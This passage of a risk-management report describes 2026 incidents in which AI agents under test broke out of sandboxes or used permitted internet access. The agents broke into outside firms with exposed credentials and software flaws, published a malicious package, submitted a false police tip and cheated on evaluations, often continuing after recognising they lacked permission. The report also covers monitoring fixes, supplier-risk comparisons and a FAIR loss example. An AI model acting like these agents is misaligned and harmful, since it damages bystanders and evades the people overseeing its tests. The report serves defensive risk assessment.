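AISI accepts part of the blame. In some runs, a mistake in the task led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the rules. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, AISI's longer technical report lists five possible contributing factors, including that nobody had explicitly told the agents what they could not do on the internet. AISI also said that it had judged open access an acceptable risk for earlier models and had been too slow to revisit that decision as models improved. The same is probably true of the labs.

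### The false police tip

A test can affect outsiders even when nobody has asked the model to hack something, as someone had in the cases so far. Anthropic had set Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On July 18, it opened a Philadelphia police web page about unsolved murders and submitted a tip, claiming to remember someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model had instructions not to log in, make purchases or enter personal data, but they did not rule out submitting forms.

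The website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to investigators, who could otherwise have spent weeks on a witness who did not exist. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them on October 7, 81 days after the event. The police reasonably called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

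Two days later Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Besides the tip, it describes models that ran commands on outside servers through a basic software flaw, reached data that required a token or a fee, and got around limits on which web pages they could fetch. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic says it notified each agency and briefed the White House. It judged the real-world impact minimal and these cases significantly less severe than the four break-ins.

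That judgement seems fair, but these cases mean that more outsiders could be affected. Mythos 5 and Opus 4.7 reached companies with weak passwords or exposed systems. The Philadelphia police had only a public web form, which most organisations also have.

### How long outsiders waited

The dates show how much depends on whether someone was watching a test while it ran.

| Case | Event | Discovery | Notice to outsiders | Publication |
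|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, fourth break-in | January | August | By September 9 | September 9 |
| Anthropic, other three | April at the earliest | July 24 | July 27, with one victim still out of reach | July 30 |
| Philadelphia police tip | July 18 | By October 7 | October 7 | October 9 |
| AISI | July 25 to 28 | July 28 | By August 4 | August 4 |
| OpenAI model at Irregular | OpenAI gave no date | By July 29 | By August 4 | August 4 |

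AISI found its problem in three days because a security team was monitoring its network. That monitoring was general, and AISI says a system built to watch the test itself could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner. Anthropic already had records of the break-ins but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of its records. Once it searched properly, it found three incidents in a day and started telling the victims three days later. Most of the delay came before that search, so a contract requiring notice within 72 hours of discovery would have done little to help the company that Opus 4.6 broke into in January.

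### Different causes and what they mean for a buyer

Calling all these incidents "AI escapes" obscures their different causes, and a buyer needs different evidence for each cause.

OpenAI's agents escaped a sandbox on their way to Hugging Face by using a flaw that the sandbox's owners did not know about. Checking the sandbox's settings beforehand would not have revealed it. A buyer worried about this kind of failure should look for signs that the lab expects its sandbox to fail at some point and has other barriers, live monitoring, and someone authorized to stop a test. Old test results are of limited use because a sandbox that contained last year's model may not contain this year's.

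Irregular's sandbox was misconfigured, and the models used a connection that was already open. This should be the easiest kind of failure to prevent. Anthropic acknowledges that checking every route to the internet before the tests and watching the logs during them would have helped expose the problem sooner. It is also the easiest kind for a buyer to ask about, because a lab either has a record of such checks or does not. Buyers also have to ask about contractors' environments, which the lab may know less about than it thinks.

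AISI's sandbox worked as intended. The agents reached the internet without breaking out, because AISI had given them access. In the police tip case, Anthropic also gave a model access to live websites, with instructions that left too much open. Stronger containment would not have prevented either case. A buyer needs to know who decides that a test requires the live internet, how narrowly they limit the test, and whether they reconsider when a more capable model arrives.

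The causes can overlap. AISI's mistakes in setting the task made some runs harder than intended, and Anthropic's September findings suggest that the models' recklessness made every weakness in their surroundings more dangerous. But distinguishing the causes helps in judging a lab's claim that it has fixed the problem, because verifying a network setting is a good response to what happened at Irregular but a poor one to what happened at Hugging Face.

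### What the labs and testers changed

Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of its unreleased models and restarted them under new rules, which it explained on August 31. Outside testers should now keep the internet off by default, verify this before every evaluation, and have the model try to escape under close supervision before the real test begins. They should confirm that the task is solvable, because agents with an impossible task tend to look for a way around it. They should also monitor each run live and end it if the model goes out of bounds. In response to the Irregular cases, testers should tell a model "You should not access the internet" instead of telling it that no connection exists, so that the instruction still applies if the connection turns out to be open.

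Anthropic built a system for its internal tests that blocks attempts to break out and alerts a human. In October, after finding the police tip and the related cases, it also turned off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it can show that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

AISI has adopted tighter network controls and is adding live monitoring. Open internet access is no longer standard in its cyber tests, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Irregular paused the evaluations involved, added safeguards and began writing a paper on safe testing practice. OpenAI promised to review how it approves risky outside tests, how it expects testers to isolate and monitor them, and how quickly everyone must report an incident.

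These are sensible changes, although most of the evidence for them so far comes from the organisations themselves. Anthropic's rules also leave out the partners that have access to Mythos 5 without the usual cyber safeguards. In August, Anthropic was still developing separate practices for them. This gap should concern some enterprises, because a partner with this access is running on its own network the model that caused the PyPI incident, and has in effect taken on the risks of a testing contractor.

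## What SolarWinds and later vendor failures do and do not teach

Much of what companies now do about software suppliers dates from the SolarWinds attack of 2020, in which Russian intelligence used the company's software updates to get into its customers' networks. Security teams are likely to compare it with the 2026 break-ins. The comparison is useful in some respects, but the best-known remedies from SolarWinds would not have protected Hugging Face.

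### How the SolarWinds attack worked

SolarWinds makes Orion, software that monitors an organisation's network and manages the devices on it, so customers give it wide access. Many US federal agencies used it. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits those agencies for Congress, traced the SolarWinds attack in *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private-Sector Response (infographic)* (2021).

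The Russian Foreign Intelligence Service first broke into SolarWinds' network and added test code to Orion as a trial. Starting in February 2020, it hid code in a file that SolarWinds, unaware of the code, later released in Orion updates. Customers installed these like any other update, and the hidden code gave the intruders a backdoor for entering their networks remotely.

The updates carried SolarWinds' genuine digital signature. A signature lets a customer confirm who released software and that nobody has altered it since. The intruders had altered Orion before SolarWinds signed it, so customers who checked the signature would have found nothing wrong.

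SolarWinds estimated that nearly 18,000 customers received a compromised update. The intruders exploited far fewer of them, mainly for espionage. In February 2021 the White House put the number at nine federal agencies and about 100 companies, or less than 1% of those who received the update. The other recipients still had to investigate whether they had been exploited.

The hidden code went unnoticed for about nine months. In November 2020 the security company FireEye, an Orion customer, detected an intrusion into its systems and later told SolarWinds that Orion was the source. Microsoft told several federal agencies that intruders had breached their unclassified systems. On December 13 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect federal networks, issued agencies an emergency directive on how to respond.

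GAO's 2021 account dates the first break-in at SolarWinds to September 2019. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2022) dates it to January 2019, citing SolarWinds' chief executive. If the earlier date is right, the intruders had been inside the supplier for almost two years before anyone raised the alarm.

### CrowdStrike and Salesloft Drift

A supplier can also cause great harm without an attack. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update for its Falcon software, which runs in the Windows kernel, and about 8.5 million computers crashed, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals and banks lost the use of important systems. CrowdStrike withdrew the update in about 80 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the computers by hand. Releasing the update to a small group of customers first would probably have prevented most of the damage,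 and CrowdStrike later adopted staged releases for such updates.

CrowdStrike later advised OpenAI on its investigation of the July break-in, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Neither company's failure was intended to hurt anyone. But a faulty file cannot cause damage in a new way once its maker withdraws it, whereas OpenAI's agents found a new way out after the company rebuilt its package service.

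The Salesloft Drift thefts of August 2025 involved attackers but no faulty or tampered product. Customers connected Drift, Salesloft's AI chat agent for sales teams, to their other systems, such as the sales database Salesforce, and Drift kept access tokens that let it use those systems without a password. Hackers stole the tokens and, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group, used them from August 8 to at least August 18 to export large volumes of data from customers' Salesforce accounts. The Hacker News (2025) reported that Google knew of more than 700 organisations that might be affected.

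Salesloft confirmed the breach on August 19 and cut all connections between Drift and Salesforce the next day, according to the security company Field Effect. On August 28, Google confirmed that the hackers also had tokens for Drift's email connection, which gave them limited access to some customers' Google Workspace accounts. Decipher's *UNC6395 Expands Data Theft Campaign to Email OAuth Tokens* (2025) reports that Google advised customers to treat every token they had given Drift as stolen.

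Drift's "AI" label had little to do with the breach. An ordinary calendar program holding the same tokens would have been just as dangerous. Tokens that had narrow permissions and expired quickly would have been much less useful to a thief.

### Five points of comparison

| Case | Attacker | Route | Victim's relation to the source | Who noticed | Control likely to have helped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
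| SolarWinds, 2020 | Russian intelligence | Tampered update | Customer | FireEye, a victim | Better protection of the system that builds updates |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | None | Faulty update | Customer | Victims, at once | Staged release |
| Salesloft Drift, 2025 | Hackers | Stolen access tokens | Customer | Salesloft and Google confirmed it | Narrow, short-lived tokens |
| Hugging Face, 2026 | OpenAI's test agents | Exposed credentials and software flaws | Host to OpenAI, bystander to the test | Hugging Face | Stopping the tests after the June alert |
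| Tests at Irregular, 2026 | Labs' models under test | Internet connection left open | Bystander | Anthropic and Irregular, from records | Checking the connection before each test |
| UK AI Security Institute, 2026 | Agents under test | Internet access that the institute had allowed | Bystander | The institute's security staff | Narrower access and live monitoring |

In the first three cases, the victims were customers who could ask the supplier about its controls, limit what its product could reach, or buy from someone else. The victims in 2026 had no such influence over the tests, and a lab or tester held the control most likely to have helped. These victims could still have made themselves harder to break into. Anthropic's models got in through weak passwords and other basic flaws, which any organisation can fix without knowing who might exploit them.

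### Where the comparison with SolarWinds holds

Companies learned from SolarWinds to worry about systems that they trust and seldom watch. That lesson applies well inside OpenAI, where the agents got out through the internet connection of a trusted package service. The backdoor in Orion also depended on an outside connection, and it stopped working when Microsoft and other companies redirected the traffic between infected machines and the intruders. Both cases are good reasons to limit which outside addresses a trusted server can contact, even when nobody has found anything wrong with it.

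Salesloft Drift is the better precedent for the Hugging Face incident, because in both cases the intruders used other people's credentials to move from one system to the next. A company that responded to the Drift thefts by listing its tokens, making them expire sooner and cutting their permissions would also have limited the damage from the agents, even if it had not foreseen that a model taking a test might steal credentials.

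In both the SolarWinds and Hugging Face cases, a victim raised the alarm, not the organisation where the trouble began. It would be unwise to rely on victims noticing. FireEye's business was detecting intrusions, and Hugging Face had its own monitoring system. Thousands of other Orion customers installed the same update, and none raised an alarm that led to the discovery of the compromise. Neither of the victims that Anthropic reached in July had noticed anything. Companies need to look for intrusions themselves and have someone ready to take a lab's call about any they miss.

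In several of these cases, the first notice also understated the damage. Google had to extend its warning about Drift from one connection to all of them, and the first notices from Hugging Face and Anthropic were incomplete. This can happen without bad faith, because investigators publish before they finish. A customer acting on the first notice should therefore treat the damage it describes as a minimum. Replacing every credential that the intruder might have seen takes some staff time, but waiting for proof about each one can give the intruder weeks of extra access.

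### Where the comparison breaks down

D'Souza (2021), in *Federal Agencies Need to Implement Recommendations to Manage Supply Chain Risks*, told Congress that none of 23 US civilian agencies had fully adopted seven basic practices for managing supply chain risk when the SolarWinds attack came to light. Only three had an approach for identifying and documenting their technology supply chains, six had a process for reviewing suppliers before choosing them, and none had a process for assessing supply chain risk across the whole agency. GAO made 145 recommendations, and five months later no agency had fully carried them out. The practices probably would not have stopped the attack, because an ordinary supplier review was unlikely to find hidden code that SolarWinds itself had missed. But they would have helped agencies find out faster where they were running Orion.

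In May 2021 President Biden signed an executive order on cybersecurity intended to make software sold to the government safer. It promoted better protection for the systems in which suppliers build software. It also promoted the software bill of materials, a list of a program's components that lets customers quickly check whether they are running something with a known flaw. NIST's 2022 guidance on supply chain risk addressed the order's requirements.

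These are good responses to a tampered product, but OpenAI's test agents got into Hugging Face through flaws in its own system for processing datasets, not through an infected update from OpenAI. A list of every component in the software Hugging Face bought would not have included the agents, and checking signatures would not have kept them out. The software that Hugging Face published was clean, so its customers did not face the kind of attack that SolarWinds' customers did.

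Component lists would not have helped much at OpenAI either. OpenAI knew it was running Artifactory but did not know about the flaws its agents found there. A component list can only help identify flaws that someone has already reported.

Among the 2026 cases, the malicious package that Anthropic's Mythos 5 published on PyPI is the most like SolarWinds, because the harm spread through software that other people's systems installed. One of the 15 systems that installed it was a scanner at a security company that routinely installs new packages to look for malware. Anthropic believes that the scanner treated packages from PyPI as safe to install. The remedy still differs from SolarWinds because the package was new. There was no trusted original to tamper with, and a valid signature would only have confirmed that the package came from its unknown publisher. Running unfamiliar packages where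 they cannot reach real credentials would have been far more useful.

Victims of SolarWinds could also check more easily whether they were exposed, because CISA could name the product and organisations could search their networks for it. An organisation with no part in an AI lab's tests may share no product, contract or supplier with the lab, so it has no equivalent search to run. It has to find any intrusion in its own records or wait for the lab to find it in the lab's records.

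The 2026 victims were better off than the SolarWinds victims in one respect. OpenAI and Anthropic had records of what their models did and, once they looked, had reasons to share them, whereas Russian intelligence was never going to share its records. *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, from the Internet Storm Center of the security training organisation SANS, makes a similar point. It describes Hugging Face's disclosure as the victim's view and OpenAI's as the part that Hugging Face could not supply.

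This advantage depends on the lab keeping the records and searching them. After SolarWinds, GAO found that agencies could collect only limited evidence because they had kept different amounts of data, and that sharing information with each other was often slow and difficult. OpenAI and Hugging Face had a similar problem on a smaller scale in July, when they were slow to exchange information.

### The case against SolarWinds and what it says about security statements

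SolarWinds had published a "Security Statement" on its website describing its password rules, access controls and software development methods. In October 2023 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued the company and its chief information security officer, Timothy Brown, alleging that they had defrauded investors by overstating the company's security and understating the risks. According to *SolarWinds Dismissed* (Tannenbaum and Rudawski, 2025), this was the SEC's first cybersecurity case against an individual security chief.

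In July 2024 Judge Paul Engelmayer dismissed most of the SEC's claims. He found that the company's statements about its security in press releases, blog posts and podcasts were "puffery", meaning praise too vague to support a fraud claim. He found the company's first notice about the attack acceptable because the investigation was still going on and the SEC was judging the notice with hindsight. He also rejected the SEC's argument that rules on internal accounting controls cover cybersecurity failures.

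The website statement was different because it made specific claims. The SEC alleged that the company's actual password and access practices were much worse than the statement described, and the judge let that part of the case continue. The judge wrote, as quoted by the law firm Paul, Weiss, that the statements "as pled, were materially misleading by a wide margin". The words "as pled" matter because a judge at that stage assumes that the allegations are true.

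The SEC's claims looked weaker once both sides had gathered evidence. In 2025 the SEC accepted that SolarWinds had used several of the practices it described, including complex passwords and access based on a person's role. The two sides announced a settlement in principle in July but never completed it, and on November 20, 2025, the SEC dropped the case for good. In *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025), the SEC describes the decision as an exercise of its discretion that does not necessarily reflect its position on any other case.

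No court therefore decided whether the Security Statement was false, so the case is weak evidence that regulators will punish misleading security claims. The 2024 ruling is still useful to a buyer because it separates testable claims from untestable ones. An AI lab that says "We confirm that the internet is off before every outside cyber test" has made a claim that is either true or false, while "We take safety seriously" commits it to very little. A buyer should also notice whether a statement covers the lab's research environment or only its product.

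Since December 2023, SEC rules have required public companies to report material cybersecurity incidents promptly and to describe how they manage such risks. An incident is material if it is important to the company's investors. A break-in that seriously disrupts a small third party may be too minor for a large lab to report, so the absence of reported incidents in a lab's filings is poor evidence that its tests have harmed nobody.

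Tannenbaum and Rudawski, whose firm advises companies on such cases, expect the SEC to focus on blatant misstatements that harm investors and warn that state regulators may take up other cases. In August 2026 the Alabama attorney general's office subpoenaed OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, Axios reported, and other state attorneys general asked the company to preserve internal documents.

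## Listing the ways a lab could cause harm and estimating the loss

A company cannot search its network for an AI lab the way it could search for Orion, so it has to work out its exposure from its own records. It first lists its relationships with each lab, then lists the ways the lab could harm it, and finally estimates how often each kind of harm might happen and what it would cost. The first two steps are mostly clerical and are worth doing even without the third.

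### The exposure list

For each lab, the company should search its own supplier list, customer accounts and access logs, because the same lab may appear in all of them. It should also search for testing contractors such as Irregular, which might rent storage or computing in their own names, and for vendors that build the lab's models into their products. The company may have to ask vendors which models they use.

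Most of the harm that could follow from these relations would come by one of six routes.

| Route to harm | What to write down | Does dropping the lab as a supplier end it? |
|---|---|---|
| Data the lab holds | Prompts, files and logs that the lab keeps, and for how long | Only once the lab deletes the data |
| Credentials and agent permissions | Each key or token the lab's agents hold, and what it lets them read or change | Yes, once the company cancels them |
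| Network links | Standing connections between the lab's systems and the company's | Yes, once the company closes them |
| Hosted material that a tested model might want | Test questions and answers, security research, open computing or storage | No |
| Shared fourth parties | Contractors, cloud hosts and software that the lab also relies on | Often not, because other labs may use the same ones |
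| Sudden loss of the service | Work that would stop, and how long a replacement would take | Yes, but the next supplier brings the same risk |

Organisations probably keep their worst records on credentials and permissions. In *What the latest disclosure means for organizations deploying AI agents*, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler observes that many organisations inventory their AI uses, but far fewer record which agents are running, which credentials they use and what they may do without approval. It suggests starting with the most business-critical agents if a complete list would take too long. That is sensible, although a forgotten trial agent with broad permissions could be more dangerous than a business-critical one that somebody monitors.

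Hosted material is the route to harm that an ordinary vendor review is most likely to miss. Hugging Face held datasets that seemed to contain test solutions, but a model under test may also look for tools. Modal's chief technology officer told Axios that the customer whose container the agents took over had left open an address where anyone on the internet could run code. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol registered accounts with outside network services during AISI's July test while looking for a way to complete its task. A company that offers free accounts, storage or computing should therefore list these services as possible routes to harm, even if it has never stored a test question.

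A company can lose a lab's service even when nobody attacks it. In June 2026 Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 because of an export control directive from the US Department of Commerce, and it restored customers' access to Fable 5 on July 1. The interruption lasted two weeks according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, and three according to DeepLearning.AI's *Fable's Return and Fallout*. The TechRadar opinion piece *AI vendor dependency is becoming a resilience risk* argues that customers paid too little attention to how one outside decision had removed a service they depended on, and recommends that companies work out how they would keep operating if access changed overnight.

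Buying from a second lab helps only if that lab keeps working when the first one fails. Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026) describes a study by Zurich Insurance Group and the University of St. Gallen that distinguishes two reasons it might not. The first is concentration risk, the shared dependence that Holland & Hart also warned about. The second is correlation risk, in which two AI products with no common supplier make the same mistake because they learned from similar data. The study drew on 50 interviews, 36 of them with Zurich's own executives. It is a good source for listing possible harms but not for estimating losses, because it did not measure how often such failures happen.

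No list will cover every exposure. When Irregular invents a company for a test, it typically checks that no real company or website has the same name. According to Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, the check missed one real website because its address was not widely known. The website's owner could not reasonably have foreseen that a testing contractor would pick the site's name for an invented company.

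### Ranking labs by what they can reach

Spending is a poor guide to how much harm a supplier could cause, though it is the easiest way to rank a long list of suppliers because the finance department already has the figures. NIST's *Key Practices in Cyber SCRM*, a 2021 report based largely on company case studies, gives six criteria for deciding how critical a supplier is, and only one concerns revenue. The others are whether the supplier handles critical data, how much data it can see, whether it has access to the company's network, whether an attacker could get into the company through it and, for technology companies, whether an attacker could reach their customers that way.

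NIST was thinking of criminals or spies who compromise a supplier. The same criteria apply when the threat comes from a lab's own agents, because the potential harm in both cases depends on how far an attacker or agent could get starting from the supplier's position.

A company can rank labs by the worst harm that each lab's access would allow. Labs whose agents can change production systems, or the software that the company ships to customers, belong at the top. Labs that hold sensitive data or can read internal systems but change nothing come next, and labs that receive only public text come last. The company should rank each lab by its most dangerous route rather than an average, because having ten harmless connections doesn't reduce the damage a lab could do through one that can alter the main code repository.

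Ranking labs by the harm they could cause can reverse the order that spending would give. Suppose a company pays one lab $3 million a year for a chatbot that can access only published product manuals, while a few engineers are trying out another lab's coding agent for free and have let it change production code. The free agent deserves the closer review. Spending is still worth recording because it gives a rough idea of how much work would stop if the service disappeared and how responsive the lab might be to the customer's questions.

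Ranking by reach covers only the access a company has knowingly given, which is a serious limitation. Dropping a lab as a supplier does not remove bystander risk. If Hugging Face had closed OpenAI's account in June, the exposed credentials and software flaws that the agents used would still have been there.

The list therefore needs one more entry, for a break-in by any lab's or tester's models, and that entry should stay even if the company ends all its contracts with labs. Ending a contract can make this risk slightly worse, because a company with no relationship to the lab may not know whom to call. Hugging Face and OpenAI identified the source of the break-in by talking to each other.

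### Estimating loss with the FAIR method

Many companies only rank their risks or colour each one red, amber or green. The security team at Swisscom, a Swiss telecoms company, examined such ratings and found that they were open to bias and that nobody could say exactly what "red" or "high" meant, according to ISACA's *Case Study*. Ratings also don't help a company budget, because it cannot tell from "high" whether a $50,000 safeguard is worth buying.

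A common alternative is Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR), which The Open Group, an industry standards body, publishes in two parts. The Open Group's *Risk Taxonomy (O-RT)* defines risk as the "probable frequency and probable magnitude of future loss". In the simplest version, an analyst multiplies the two:

expected yearly loss = loss events per year × average loss per event

The companion standard, The Open Group's *Risk Analysis (O-RA)*, describes how to estimate the numbers. The analyst first describes a specific loss scenario, stating who bears the loss, which asset is affected, what acts against it, and what the company would see. Different kinds of loss need separate scenarios. A leak and an outage at the same lab have different causes and costs, and a single estimate for "AI lab risk" would be almost impossible to check.

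Next comes frequency. If the loss has happened several times, the analyst can estimate its frequency directly. Otherwise it may help to split the frequency into two parts:

loss events per year = attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds

For break-ins by test agents, it helps to estimate the number of attempts separately from the share that would succeed, because a company knows much more about its own defences than about a lab's tests. It can use security reviews to estimate the success rate, so most of its uncertainty will be about the number of attempts.

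FAIR's way of estimating the chance that an attacker acts fits AI agents badly. It treats that chance as depending on what the attacker expects to gain, how hard the attack looks and how likely punishment seems. The Open Group notes that deterrence may not work on non-human attackers. The July agents often recognised that they lacked permission and nearly always continued anyway, so an analyst should give little weight to warnings or the threat of prosecution when estimating how often test agents would try to get in.

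The total loss is the sum of six forms of loss: lost productivity, the cost of responding, replacement of assets, fines and judgments, lost competitive advantage, and damage to reputation. The sum includes only the company's own losses, so harm to customers counts only through how they respond, such as by suing or leaving. This keeps the arithmetic clear, but a company that cares about its customers for their own sake will want to record their losses separately.

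Each input should be a range, because a single number would suggest knowledge that nobody has. The Open Group asks for ranges that analysts are 90% sure contain the true value. To test a range, it has the analyst imagine choosing between winning $1,000 if the true value falls inside the range and winning $1,000 on a wheel that pays out 90% of the time. Anyone who would prefer the wheel has made the range too narrow. A Monte Carlo simulation then draws a value from each range, thousands of times over, to produce a spread of possible yearly losses.

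Multiplying guesses together does not improve them, and a dollar figure may look more reliable than "high" while resting on the same hunch. The Open Group says that results cannot be more precise than the inputs, and that analysts must write down their assumptions and the source of each number. That seems a sufficient defence if analysts do it. Colleagues can dispute an estimate of "one attempt every 20 years" more specifically than a rating of "amber". The estimate only needs to be what The Open Group calls "usefully precise", meaning that narrowing it further would not change the decision.

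### Why incident counts are not yearly chances

Several numbers in the 2026 disclosures look like inputs for a FAIR analysis but can't be used directly. For example, AISI found that agents acted outside the test in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%. This is a share of test runs, so it doesn't give the yearly chance of a break-in at each of a lab's partners.

The 122 are test runs, but a yearly probability has to be estimated from a number of companies observed over a number of years. The runs also took place under deliberately permissive conditions. The 19 actions in those 10 runs were far from independent because, as AISI explains, most came from one agent's sustained effort. AISI found no resulting harm, so in FAIR's terms it recorded some attempts and no loss events. It says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is in other settings.

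To turn the 8% into a yearly chance for one company, an analyst would need to know how many such runs all the labs do each year, how many of those runs can reach the internet, how many outside companies the agents approach, and how often they get in. The incident reports do not include these figures.

Anthropic's numbers show how much depends on the denominator, the number that a count is divided by.

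| Runs that reached outsiders | Divided by | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 at AISI | 122 test runs | 1 in 12 |
| 6 in the three break-ins that Anthropic found in July | About 141,000 test runs | 1 in 23,500 |
| 7 in all four of Anthropic's break-ins | About 481 million transcripts | 1 in 69 million |

The last two rates describe almost the same events. The second is about 3,000 times lower because Anthropic's wider search covered much more than hacking tests, and a break-in was much less likely in the rest. The lower rate does not mean that Anthropic's models became safer. The numerators can also overstate the number of losses, because four of the seven runs attacked the same company, which would have counted them as one loss.

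*OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, also from DeepLearning.AI, reports that a separate AISI study found five frontier models tried to cheat on its cyber evaluations in 8 to 14% of cases. AISI considers these rates a lower bound. But a model can cheat without affecting anyone outside the test, so the rates are little help in estimating how often companies are harmed.

A better denominator would be the number of comparable companies multiplied by the number of years, though deciding which companies are comparable is a matter of judgement. Hugging Face was one seriously harmed host in one year. That suggests a yearly chance of 5% per company if 20 companies hold material as attractive to a tested model as Hugging Face's, or 0.1% if 1,000 do. Both company counts are illustrations.

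The known cases are also probably an undercount, since some victims had noticed nothing and Anthropic's first search missed a break-in. AISI is auditing its past tests for similar behaviour it may have overlooked. Other labs and testers may not have searched as thoroughly, so they may have cases they have not found.

The future rate will not necessarily be higher than the disclosed one. Labs have tightened their tests since July, and all four of Anthropic's break-ins came from the same contractor's misconfigured environment, which the contractor can fix. But models keep getting more capable. Insurers have a similar problem. In a report quoted by Asia Insurance Review, the reinsurance broker Lockton Re and the AI insurance company Armilla warn that loss histories become "unreliable indicators" for AI risks that could hit many customers at once. With so little evidence, an analyst should choose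 a wide range for the rate and see whether the decision changes within it.

### A worked example

The company in this example and all its figures are invented. A data-hosting firm pays an AI lab $2.4 million a year for models and coding agents. The lab is also a customer and stores datasets with the firm. The firm has picked three scenarios from its exposure list.

| Scenario | Chance per year | Loss if it happens | Expected yearly loss |
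|---|---|---|---|
| A: the lab's test agents break in | 1% | $15 million | $150,000 |
| B: the firm loses the lab's service for two weeks | 10% | $2 million | $200,000 |
| C: data held by the lab leaks | 2% | $20 million | $400,000 |

The expected loss from all three is $750,000 a year. The calculation doesn't use the $2.4 million, and the figure for A would stay the same if the firm stopped paying the lab.

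The firm reached 1% a year for A by multiplying two estimates. It guessed that agents from the lab's tests would try to get into the firm's systems once every 20 years (5% a year) and, after a security review, that one attempt in five (20%) would succeed. The firm is 90% sure that a break-in would cost between $3 million and $40 million, with a small chance of a much larger loss. Under a log-normal distribution (a lopsided curve with a long upper tail), that range gives the average loss of about $15 million, although half of all break-ins would cost less than about $11 million.

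The 10% estimate for B has slightly more evidence behind it. If the June suspension were the only loss of service this long among four labs in three years, the rate would be one in 12 lab-years, or about 8% a year for each lab. A single event is weak evidence, but lab-years are at least the right denominator for an annual rate.

The firm trusts its estimate of A's yearly chance least, so it tries a range from 0.1% to 5%. The expected loss from A then runs from $15,000 to $750,000. The firm can no longer say which scenario is worst, because A's expected loss passes B's at a yearly chance of about 1.3% and C's at about 2.7%. It does not need to rank the scenarios, though, to decide which of four safeguards to pay for.

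| Safeguard | Yearly cost | Yearly saving if A is 0.1% | If A is 1% | If A is 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find and cancel exposed credentials (halves the chance of A) | $5,000 | $7,500 | $75,000 | $375,000 |
| Rebuild the systems that process uploads (halves the chance of A) | $200,000 | $7,500 | $75,000 | $375,000 |
| Keep a second model supplier ready (cuts the loss from B to $500,000) | $80,000 | $150,000 | $150,000 | $150,000 |
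| Send the lab less data (halves the loss from C) | $50,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 |

Three of the decisions stay the same across the whole range. The credential search costs so little that it is worthwhile even if break-ins by test agents are extremely rare. Adding a second supplier and sending less data don't depend on A. They depend on the firm's other guesses, but with plenty of room for error. The second supplier is worthwhile if B's yearly chance is above about 5.3%, and sending less data is worthwhile if C's is above 0.5%.

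Rebuilding the upload systems pays only if the chance of A is above about 2.7%, so a better estimate of that chance would be worth some effort. The order of the work also matters. If the credential search came first and really did halve the chance of a break-in, the rebuild would save only $187,500 a year even at the top of the range, which is less than it costs. The firm might still go ahead because human attackers could use the same flaws. In that case, it should add its expected losses from human attackers to the calculation rather than raise its estimate for A until the rebuild looks worthwhile, which would hide the real reason.

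The firm's largest decision is whether to drop the lab as a supplier. Doing so would remove B and C once the lab had deleted the firm's data, saving an expected $600,000 a year. Leaving makes sense only if the models and agents bring the firm less than $600,000 a year beyond what they cost. The estimate for A, which is the one the firm knows least about, does not affect this decision, because the firm would be just as exposed to A after leaving. If the firm moved its work to another lab, it would take on new versions of B and C and lose much of the saving.

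### What the average hides

The $750,000 a year in the example is an average, and the firm never loses that amount in any single year. If the three scenarios are independent and each happens at most once a year, the firm loses nothing in about 87% of years, $2 million in almost 10%, and at least $15 million in the remaining 3%. A manager who hears only "$750,000 a year" may imagine a steady cost.

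The Open Group recommends showing decision-makers this spread when the average would mislead them. A common way to show it is a loss exceedance curve, which gives the chance of losing more than any given amount. The example has so few outcomes that a short table is enough.

| Loss in one year | Chance |
|---|---|
| Any loss | 12.7% |
| $15 million or more | 3.0% |
| $20 million or more | 2.0% |
| $35 million or more | 0.02% |

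Whether a 3% chance is acceptable depends on what the firm can survive. The Open Group distinguishes a company's capacity for loss, which is how much it could lose and stay solvent, from its tolerance for loss, which is how much its managers are willing to risk. If the firm has $12 million in reserves, it could pay for a two-week outage every year for several years, but one break-in or leak at the estimated cost could bankrupt it. Over ten years, the chance of at least one loss of $15 million or more is about 26%. If A has a yearly chance of 5% instead of 1%, that ten-year chance rises to about 51%.

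Scenarios with the same expected loss can therefore need quite different treatment. If the chance of A were 1.3%, A and B would each have an expected loss of about $200,000 a year. The firm could reasonably pay for B out of income, but for A it would want insurance, larger reserves or stronger defences, even if these cost somewhat more than the expected loss they prevent. It should count on the lab to repay only what it could collect under the contract's liability cap, the most one party can recover from the other.

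The table also assumes that the scenarios are independent. FAIR generally makes this assumption about its factors, but it may be wrong here. In July, OpenAI's test agents attacked both Hugging Face and OpenAI itself. OpenAI reported no effect on customer data, but one failure could plausibly harm a host and also leak data the lab holds. Suppose that half of all break-ins at the firm came with such a leak, while the individual chances of A and C stayed the same. The average loss would still be $750,000, but the chance of losing $35 million or more in a year would rise from 0.02% to 0.5%.

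A low estimate also doesn't show how easily it could change. The Open Group suggests calling a risk "fragile" if attempts are frequent and only one control keeps losses rare. Anthropic has acknowledged that its cyber evaluations had been relying largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment, and the break-ins followed when that layer failed. A risk is "unstable" if losses are rare only because there have been few attempts. A host with weak defences that no test agent has yet visited faces an unstable risk. It could honestly put its yearly chance of a break-in at 0.1%, but that estimate could be out of date as soon as a lab started a test whose answers seemed to be on the host's servers.

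## Questions to put to a lab about its research environment

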